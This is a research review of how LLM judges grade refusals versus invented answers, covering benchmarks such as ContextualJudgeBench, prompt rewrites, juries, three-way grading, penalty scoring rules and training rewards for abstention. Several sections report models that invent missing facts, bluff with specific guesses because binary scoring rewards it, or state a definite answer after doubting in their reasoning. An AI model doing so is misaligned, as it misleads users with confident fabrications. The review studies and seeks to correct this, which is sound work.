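Newer models start with the same leaning. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used part of ContextualJudgeBench to test open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3.5 series. They didn't ask these models for a verdict. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, given the question and the text, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

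score = Σ log p(token | question, text and earlier tokens)

The response with the higher score wins, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before further training, the models got 74–93% of the answerable pairs right and 20–36% of the unanswerable ones. A model can therefore favor an invented answer simply because it would be more likely to write one. This could help explain why o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which are general models rather than fine-tuned judges, also lean toward substantive answers.

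Franzone and colleagues then trained some of the models on 1,600 other pairs from the benchmark and 940 pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Ministral-8B improved from 30% to 78% on unanswerable questions and from 74% to 93% on answerable ones, so it hadn't just switched to preferring refusals. The test had only about 50 unanswerable pairs, but the 95% intervals (19–44% before training and 65–87% after) are far apart. But the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, and the model may have learned to recognize that benchmark's style of refusal.

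The rejected responses were important for training. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses raised its accuracy across all the benchmark's criteria from 56.8% to 60.3%, while training it to prefer them over the rejected ones raised its accuracy to 72.7%.

### Judges that already know the answer

A judge might also prefer an unsupported answer because the answer matches its own knowledge. Someone who knows the elevations of both lakes could find the refusal unhelpful, whatever the text says. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) showed that judges in reference-based grading sometimes put their own knowledge above the material they receive.

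The experiment used questions from four datasets, with each correct reference answer replaced by a false one. Some replacements were plausible (Iceland is made up of a series of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes"). Others were random answers of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell, an unrelated person. The judge had to grade answers against the false reference, so it should pass an answer that named Bing Russell and fail one that named Shere Khan.

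The table shows how often four of the thirteen judges gave the right verdict on questions from Natural Questions. The first number in each cell is for random replacements and the second for plausible ones.

| Judge | Answer matches the false reference (should pass) | Answer is true but contradicts the reference (should fail) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% / 71.2% | 91.7% / 96.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% / 98.4% | 74.1% / 87.2% |
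| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% / 99.3% | 83.6% / 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% / 99.6% | 92.6% / 97.0% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that matched a random false reference. A person might also suspect a mistake in an answer key that listed Bing Russell, so the plausible replacements are the fairer test. GPT-4o rejected 29% of the answers that matched those.

Two further results suggest that the judges' own knowledge was responsible. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own answer as the replacement, the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. Judges also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where their beliefs would be weaker.

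The verdicts in the right-hand column most closely match the problem with refusals, because the error there is accepting an answer that agrees with the judge's training but that the supplied material doesn't support. GPT-4o seldom made this error, wrongly passing 0.5% to 14.5% of such answers across the four datasets. Yet it failed to choose the correct refusal in both orders on 48% of Xu and colleagues' unanswerable pairs. Llama-3.3-70B was more susceptible to the error, passing 58% of the true answers that contradicted the reference on science questions with random replacements.

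A text that omits a fact doesn't contradict what the judge believes, as a false reference does, so judges may rely on their own knowledge more often in the refusal task than these figures suggest. But this explanation applies only if the judge thinks the invented answer is true, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the invented answers happened to be true. Questions about fictional companies, like the toolmaker with no revenue figure for 2019, would settle whether this explanation is correct, because no judge could have learned the answer in training.

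GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points when the reference was false, so at least one newer judge has largely stopped overriding references. This doesn't show how GPT-5 would grade a refusal.

### Judges that plausible reasoning persuades

The invented answers in ContextualJudgeBench came from a prompt that asked for reasoning, which the answer about the lakes includes. A judge may find an unsupported conclusion more acceptable when a plausible argument precedes it.

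Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with images. They gave fourteen judges an image, a question and one proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer the same and added different explanations. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. Arguments that used persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than plain ones.

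The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with a plain justification and 23.3% without. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, C the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, then:

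Ability to discriminate: d′ = z(W) − z(C)

Threshold for accepting: c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

A lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Using the average rates above, d′ changes little, from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with a plain justification, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations therefore made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without making them clearly better or worse at spotting errors.

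Such a shift would produce the pattern in the refusal results, with high scores on answerable questions and low ones on unanswerable questions. The shift doesn't require the judge to identify the correct answer or favor figures. Generic text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so the content has to support the particular answer to produce the shift.

This may not apply to refusals, for two reasons. Cai and colleagues' judges checked answers against images one at a time and never chose between an answer and a refusal. In ContextualJudgeBench, the refusals also gave plausible reasons, because the prompt required them to say what was missing. If any good explanation can persuade judges, a refusal that identifies the missing elevations should benefit too.

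Explanations also affect some judges more than others. When wrong answers came with an explanation, the eight open-weight judges rejected about 20 percentage points fewer of them. For four of the six commercial judges, the drop was 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included, although on a separate set of images Luna accepted more of them with an explanation.

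## Judge prompts that say when a refusal is right

Clearer instructions might be enough to correct a judge that accepts substantive answers too readily. Rewriting a prompt is much easier than retraining a judge, and anyone who grades with a general model can do it. Xu and colleagues tried three prompts on ContextualJudgeBench. The most explicit one made most judges choose refusals more often, but on average the judges lost as much accuracy on answerable questions as they gained on unanswerable ones.

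### Three prompts for the same pairs

The standard prompt already contained the rule about refusing when the text is insufficient, but it still produced the low scores on correct refusals. The rule was only one sentence in a list that also covered completeness, conciseness, order and length.

The structured prompt required the judge to label each response faithful or unfaithful before comparing them. If only one was faithful, that one had to win. Xu and colleagues chart the results without giving exact figures. Most judges' scores moved only slightly, in either direction, and even the sets that tested faithfulness improved only marginally. Xu and colleagues suggest that the format was too unlike the judges' training. The prompt also never required the judge to check whether the text contained the answer. A judge that accepted $43.2 million as a fair estimate of the toolmaker's 2019 revenue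 could label the invented answer faithful and go on to the comparison.

The third prompt replaced the ordered criteria with a single criterion chosen to suit the pair. For refusals, the criterion was "refusal validity", with a one-sentence definition of when a refusal is correct.

### What the judges gained and lost

The table shows consistent accuracy with refusal validity as the named criterion, and in parentheses the change in percentage points from the standard prompt.

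| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% (−28.0) | 93.6% (+50.4) | +22.4 |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 8.4% (−66.0) | 88.4% (+62.0) | −4.0 |
| Prometheus-7B | 3.6% (−8.8) | 76.8% (+32.8) | +24.0 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 32.0% (−38.8) | 46.8% (+24.8) | −14.0 |
| Park and colleagues' judge (8B) | 54.0% (−10.8) | 18.4% (+7.2) | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.4% (−19.2) | 72.8% (+24.8) | +5.6 |
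| SFRJudge-70B | 69.6% (−18.0) | 36.8% (+4.4) | −13.6 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.0% (−0.4) | 12.8% (+1.6) | +1.2 |
| Self-taught evaluator (70B) | 69.2% (+19.2) | 5.6% (−36.4) | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.6% (−19.6) | 39.6% (+16.8) | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% (−14.4) | 60.4% (+8.4) | −6.0 |
| o1 | 94.8% (−1.2) | 47.2% (−1.2) | −2.4 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% (+0.4) | 40.4% (+6.0) | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% (−2.8) | 58.4% (+6.4) | +3.6 |
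| Average of all 20 judges | 50.0% (−13.7) | 46.2% (+13.2) | −0.5 |

Fifteen of the 20 judges improved on unanswerable questions, and 14 of those 15 got worse on answerable ones. The exception, o3-mini, gained 15 pairs out of 250. Xu and colleagues conclude from the unanswerable set that specific prompting can somewhat reduce concreteness bias. Across both sets, though, most judges seem to have become more willing to pick refusals without getting better at telling when a refusal is right.

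Selene Mini was the extreme case, going from mostly rejecting refusals to accepting nearly all of them, whatever the text contained. Llama-3.1-8B did much the same, and its total rose only because it now picked the refusal in both orders instead of switching its choice when the order changed. The large reasoning models lost little on answerable questions but also gained little.

The definition in the prompt may be part of the cause. It covers when a refusal is correct but not when one is wrong, so a weak judge could easily take it as a hint to choose the refusal. Unlike the standard prompt, this one also included a rule against giving more or less than the user asked for. A refusal gives less, which might be why the Self-taught evaluator shifted so far in the opposite direction. Because the prompts differ in several ways, the results can't isolate the effect of naming the criterion.

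### Why conciseness improved and the average barely moved

Across the benchmark's eight sets, average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 45.8% when the prompt gave the judges the criterion. Nearly all of the increase came from the two conciseness sets, where accuracy rose from 20.8% to 54.1% on answers to questions and from 26.6% to 38.7% on summaries. The changes on the two refusal sets canceled out, and accuracy on the faithfulness and completeness sets hardly changed. Xu and colleagues also point out that the judges were about as likely as before to change their verdict when the order of the answers changed.

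Conciseness was the easiest case to fix. In the question-answering pairs, the better response averaged 116 tokens and the worse one 281, often because a model had padded it with quotations from the text. Under the standard prompt, a judge had to consider faithfulness and completeness first, and the quotations could make the padded response look stronger on both. When conciseness was the only criterion, the judge could pick the shorter response.

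Judges' scores on unanswerable refusals improved for a similar reason, since the criterion named in the prompt countered a preference that had been lowering them. For refusals, though, the benchmark has a matching set where refusing is wrong, and the results on that set revealed the downside of naming the criterion. The conciseness sets have no such counterpart under the same prompt, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score very well on them.

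Naming the criterion is also hard outside a benchmark. Xu and colleagues knew which set each pair came from, but someone grading a mixed batch of answers would first have to find the pairs in which a refusal was the issue. A program or a model could probably do that, because it is usually obvious when one answer refuses and the other doesn't. That would only identify the criterion, though, and whether the refusal is right would still depend on the text.

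A judge can also write its own criteria for each question, which doesn't require such advance knowledge. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using the rubric-writing prompt from EvalPlanner. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 76.0% on answerable questions and from 52.0% to 57.6% on unanswerable ones, which was better than the result from naming the criterion. GEval, which combines a self-written rubric with a majority vote, raised accuracy to 78.0% and 58.8%. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, also improved on both sets with GEval, but EvalPlanner's prompt lowered its accuracy on unanswerable questions from 22.8% to 20.8%.

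Another method, RevisEval, has the judge revise one of the two responses and use the result as a reference. With GPT-4o-mini, RevisEval raised accuracy to 90.8% on answerable questions but lowered it to 12.8% on unanswerable ones. A judge biased toward substantive answers will probably produce a reference with the same bias.

### Warnings about doubt and false authority

Instructions have also had mixed effects on how judges grade hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports two attempts to stop Llama-3-70B from marking down correct answers that sound unsure. One added the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" to the prompt, where epistemic markers are phrases of certainty or doubt. The other had the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy first without and then with a phrase of doubt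 added to the correct answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4's correct answers, graded with a reference | Pairs, with doubt on the right answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% → 91.8% (−3.0) | 88.5% → 72.0% (−16.5) |
| With the warning | 93.6% → 89.3% (−4.3) | 88.3% → 74.1% (−14.2) |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.6% → 80.0% (−13.6) | 94.8% → 87.1% (−7.7) |

The researchers conclude that both the warning and reasoning make the judge more robust, though neither solves the problem. Their conclusion holds for the pairs, where reasoning more than halved the penalty, but not for correct answers graded with a reference, where the penalty grew slightly with the warning and more than quadrupled with reasoning.

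Reasoning may help with pairs because the judge has no answer key and has to work out which response is right. Its accuracy on plain pairs rose too. When there is a key, a quick comparison is usually enough, and further reasoning can lead the judge to object that an answer containing "I cannot provide a definitive answer" isn't an answer. The warning doesn't tell the judge what to do, and a judge could take "deceiving" as a reason to distrust the whole answer.

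More explicit warnings have worked better with newer judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested such warnings in October 2026 on 500 pairs for each bias. The standard prompt already asked the judge to be objective. The longer version described the bias, explained why the feature behind it isn't evidence, and told the judge not to penalize answers that sound unsure. The researchers also tried a second pass, in which the judge reviewed its verdict for bias and decided again.

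| Judge | Invented citations: standard prompt | With warning | With self-review | Confident wrong answer: standard prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

These gains are large for invented citations, but the right answer never had a citation in that test. A judge could therefore improve just by distrusting any answer with a source, as the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study seemed to do. There is also no score for the same pairs without the citations, so some of the original errors may have had other causes.

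The self-review failed on a question that asked what link Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the wrong one was that Wakefield had documented one. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that the paper was fraudulent but stood by the wrong answer because it addressed the question more directly. A judge could defend an invented revenue figure over a refusal in the same way. Of the 106 pairs with invented citations that Claude first got wrong, the self-review corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62.

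Writing the warning requires knowing the likely bias in advance. When Claude reviewed its verdicts for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on invented citations was 80.8%, only two points above the standard prompt. With a list of all seven biases in the study, it reached 84.4%, the same as when it was told which bias to look for. A general checklist may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a specific warning, although none of the seven biases concerned refusals.

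### Juries and repeated votes

Xu and colleagues took the majority verdict from juries of three judges instead of relying on a single judge. The judges in one jury had 8 billion parameters each, and those in the other had 70 billion. Each jury did better than its strongest member on at most a few sets.

A majority helps when most of the voters are usually right, and these judges were usually wrong about correct refusals. If three judges are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is:

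p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The three small judges had consistent accuracies of 12.0%, 26.4% and 22.0% on unanswerable questions. The formula gives 10%, which is worse than any of them alone. For the larger judges, which had accuracies of 11.2%, 42.0% and 32.4%, it gives 19%.

The jurors also agreed very little with each other. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was barely above 0.2 even on the best set. The low agreement seems to have been mostly noise, though it can be useful when each judge is good at something different.

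They also sampled ten verdicts from each judge, with some randomness, and took the majority, but this made little difference either. They suggest that the judges had seen few tasks of this kind in training, so repeated sampling had no better verdict to find. Taking more votes also doesn't remove a judge's preference for one position. Gu and colleagues found something similar with missing attachments, where taking five votes didn't change GPT-3.5's score.

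Combining methods can help on general questions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges, using 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had also graded. The best strategy combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers swapped. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not significant. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the method records a tie when the two runs disagree, which counts as correct if people also called the pair a tie.

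The test wasn't about refusals, and the rubric might penalize them. It scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, so a refusal such as "The text does not give revenue for 2019" could easily lose points on completeness and depth.

### Rewriting a prompt for the invented revenue figure

Suppose a developer starts with this prompt for the toolmaker pair:

> Read the text, the question and the two responses, and choose the better response. Consider helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail.

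Like Zheng and colleagues' default prompt, this doesn't tell the judge to look for 2019 in the text. The developer could add an answerability check:

> First copy out the words in the text that give the fact the user asked for. An estimate based on other figures does not count. If there are no such words, prefer a response that says what is missing. If there are, prefer a response that gives the fact correctly.

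The judge now has to search the text, and it has a rule for both cases, unlike in the refusal-validity prompt. The sentence about estimates matters because the midpoint between the 2018 and 2020 figures is $43.75 million, so a judge could find $43.2 million quite reasonable.

Xu and colleagues didn't test an instruction like this, but there is evidence that models can do the check. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. They labeled 115 difficult cases by hand and had Gemini 1.5 Pro classify them. It was right in 87% of cases with instructions alone and in 93% when the prompt included a worked example. The precision and recall they report imply that four of the eight remaining mistakes were sufficient texts labeled insufficient and four were the reverse. Newer models may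 well do better.

In that test, Gemini saw only the question and the text. A judge that also sees the two responses might be influenced by them, particularly if the wrong one includes a plausible explanation. It would be safer to run the check as a separate call and pass the result to the judge. The developer could then reuse that result for both orders of the responses, and for every other response to the same question. But a mistake in the check would affect all of those verdicts.

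The check can't help a judge that misreads a long text or overlooks a figure in a table. If the developer already knows that the answer is missing, a label avoids this problem:

> A human checker found that this text does not contain the answer.

The judge prompt in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from company documents, similarly states that the text lacks the required answer and asks only whether the response is a valid refusal. Judges seem to be good at this narrower task. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), three models graded responses to requests known to be unanswerable, and their labels closely matched the labels that three of the researchers gave to 150 responses.

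Outside information has helped judges in other settings too. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with human graders was 0.21 without a reference answer, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.67 with a reference written by a person. Each verdict was the majority of five runs, so voting had not made up for the missing knowledge. The comparison with refusals is loose, because a judge that has the text could see from it that 2019 is missing.

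A label doesn't show whether the reason given for a refusal is true. The criteria in *EnterpriseRAG* accept any response that indicates an inability to answer, so "The text gives no revenue figures at all" would pass, although the text gives two. The label also doesn't settle how to grade a response that says the 2019 figure is missing and then offers $43.75 million as a clearly marked estimate. Outside a benchmark, usually nobody supplies a label.

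A developer who has a reliable label for whether a refusal is right may not need the judge to decide that. Franzone and colleagues built their legal training pairs this way. They removed the supporting passage and others on the same topic, so they knew the remaining text was insufficient. A model then classified each response as an attempt or an abstention, and a fixed rule preferred the abstention.

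The judge's grade then depends on the label being right, and a common shortcut for producing labels is unreliable. Many benchmarks list the documents known to answer each question. If a search returns none of them, the developers may treat the question as unanswerable, even though another document in the results may contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this shortcut with four search methods. When a search returned none of the listed documents, the results still contained the answer in 28% of cases for the weakest method and 72% for the strongest. In one case, a user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The search returned a passage that explained it, but the benchmark listed that passage as irrelevant, so a judge following the label would have marked a correct answer wrong and a refusal right.

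Kochergin and Konovalov used language models to judge whether each text contained the answer, and such judges can be too generous. But a separate, blind review by Claude Opus 5.5 found the same trend. Excluding cases where the text supported only part of the answer, it found that 70% of the "unanswerable" labels were right for the weakest search method and 21% for the strongest. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend labeling each set of search results by what it contains. In the toolmaker's case, a label made for the original text no longer applies once a better search adds an article with the 2019 figure.

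## Giving a refusal its own label and its own score

A judge that grades a refusal has to recognize that the response is a refusal and decide how much it is worth. When a reliable label shows that the text lacks the answer, a fixed rule can determine the refusal's worth, as it did for Franzone and colleagues' legal training pairs.

A refusal's score is harder to set when the question has an answer but the model can't supply it. "I don't know" is then honest but doesn't help the user. It should presumably score lower than a right answer and higher than a wrong one, but many tests score it the same as a wrong one.

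### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Three-way grading gives refusals their own label. A well-known example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. A prompted ChatGPT model compares each response with a reference answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", without judging whether a refusal is better than a wrong answer.

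Someone still has to turn the three counts into a score. Wei and colleagues use two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, c, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. If a is the share of questions attempted, the second percentage is c/a. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F = 2c ÷ (1 + a)

A model that attempts 50% of the questions and gets 30% of all the questions right has an F-score of 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 40%. The F-score only weakly discourages guessing. Another guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is 20% for this model. Wei and colleagues also describe a stricter score that subtracts p points for each wrong answer. At p = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

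Graders also differ on what counts as an attempt. Under the revised prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the test is whether the response commits to a single candidate. An answer that names Barack Obama's daughters is graded correct even if the model adds that it isn't sure and would have to double-check. A hedged answer that offers several candidates without choosing one is graded not attempted. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt and instructs the judge to ignore "linguistic cues". If judges follow them, both prompts should keep correct answers from being graded as not attempted merely because they sound unsure.

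Vague answers are harder to label. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as "not attempted" and incomplete answers as incorrect. If the reference answer is 30 September 1932 and the response is "in the autumn of 1932", a judge could reasonably choose either label. With the prompt from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, it could even choose "correct", because that prompt accepts an answer that "covers" the reference.

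This affects models that learn to be less specific when unsure, the aim of *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026). If the grader marks "autumn of 1932" as incorrect, such a model would score no worse by naming a day at random.

### How reliably judges recognize a refusal

Judges are very good at this when the answers are short. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each of the three labels, and disagreed with the grader on two.

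Longer and more varied responses are harder to judge. For *AbstentionBench*, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, Kirichenko and colleagues needed a judge that could recognize clarifying questions, corrections of false premises and partial answers as well as "I don't know". They labeled 300 responses by hand, using half to refine the judge and half to test it. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's "abstention" labels that were right, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge found.

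| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

They chose the smallest model, which was the cheapest and missed the fewest abstentions. The two larger ones missed about a quarter of them.

Errors like these can noticeably change a model's score. The figures in the table imply that Llama 3.1 8B labels about 9% of substantive answers as abstentions, and GPT-4o about 2%. If a model abstained on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions, the Llama judge would count about 53 abstentions and GPT-4o about 47. Both would make the model look worse at declining than it is, even though neither is evaluating whether it should decline.

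The *AbstentionBench* prompt doesn't fully separate judging whether the model abstained from judging whether it should have. It gives the judge a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label will tend to see abstentions where they are appropriate and overlook them where they are not. The prompt also tells the judge to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers, which is probably a mistake, since only the model's answer shows whether it abstained.

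A judge only needs to recognize the kind of response a model gives when a benchmark is designed so that every question calls for the same kind. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed key details from 539 well-formed questions, and people checked that the altered questions could not be answered without clarification. A GPT-5 judge then decided only whether a model had asked for clarification, which was correct, or committed to an answer, which was incorrect. But neither label clearly fits a model that says "I don't know" without asking anything.

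Refusals can also take forms that a judge might not expect. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to train a Qwen model to stop refusing, but one version wrote its refusals as computer code.

### Why guessing never loses under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from refusing, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. If the question asks for a stranger's birthday, a date picked at random has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" earns 0.

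Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, refusing is never the best choice, whatever a model believes about the answer. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, while a refusal has none. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn".

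Guessing can score higher than refusing even when the judge has no concreteness bias. A judge might recognize every refusal, check every date and give no credit for irrelevant detail. On 100 questions where a model's guesses have a 25% chance of being right, it would still award the model about 25 points for guessing and 0 for refusing. Better instructions in the judge's prompt wouldn't change this, because the judge has made no mistake. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore still favor the one that makes up exact dates.

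Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that are major leaderboards or part of one. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (a multiple-choice science test), SWE-bench (which tests whether a model can fix software), and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields). Language models do at least some of the grading for four of the ten.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A refusal could therefore score lower than an invented answer even if the judge follows the rubric exactly. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric and didn't test how a judge applies it. A judge might reasonably count a reply as helpful if it tells the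 user that a question has no answer.

Ten benchmarks are also a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do give credit for admitting ignorance. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "I don't know" is the right answer to many questions, such as who probably planted a bomb when the only information given is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene.

A refusal can reasonably score 0 on a test of knowledge where every question has an answer, because a model that refuses hasn't shown that it knows the answer. But developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so scoring refusals as 0 gives them a reason to prefer models that guess.

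### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers makes refusing worthwhile. Let t be the confidence that a model should have before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p can then expect:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points:

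| Confidence | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Refuse |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at about 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version *Nature* published in April 2026, gives the correct figure of 3. It also notes that giving a refusal t points (0.75 in this case) and a wrong answer 0 creates the same incentive.

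The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The *Nature* version reports SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to 63.2%. The figures for o4-mini were 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6%. The table scores these results under several rules, in points per 100 questions.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always refuses |
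|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| F-score | 23.4 | 20.9 | 0 |
| Minus 1 per wrong answer | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Minus 3 per wrong answer | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge, because when the prompt specified that refusals would earn no points, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

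In the bottom row, where the penalty is large, a model that refuses every question beats both of the others, although nobody would want to use it. Reports that give a single penalized score should therefore also give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the prompt should state the penalty so that a model can adjust. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce invented answers. The model answered each question twice and refused if the two answers disagreed. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into three categories, as in SimpleQA.

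Without a stated rule, the two-answer method reduced every model's accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer, the method raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score to 0.18 without the method and to 0.30 with it.

The researchers conclude that stating the rule makes the method worthwhile at every penalty, including zero. Their result for zero is less convincing than the others because that test really used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of refusing when they disagreed. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so they were still answering too many questions.

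Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that refuses appropriately when it knows the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess in an ordinary conversation. The right penalty also depends on the subject, since an invented elevator capacity could do far more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Scoring rules have a more direct effect when developers use them as training rewards. Some evidence suggests that rewarding only correct answers makes models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of training, and the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced appropriate abstention. Two models with extra training in reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They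 often invented missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The 24% figure is a little uncertain, because the hand-labeled responses used to check the judge came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. The binary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

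Their training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within that group. The advantage of a response is:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In a group with one refusal and three wrong answers, the binary reward gives all four −1, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. The three-way reward gives the refusal 0 and each wrong answer −1, for an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The refusal then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so the model learns to refuse.

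If the group also contains right answers, a refusal has a positive advantage only when the wrong answers outnumber the right ones. The three-way reward therefore favors refusal when the model's confidence is below about 50%.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four question sets. "Refused" is whatever remains after right and wrong answers.

| Training | Documents supplied? | Right | Wrong | Refused |
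|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated refusals. With documents, the three-way reward produced 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the binary reward, but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

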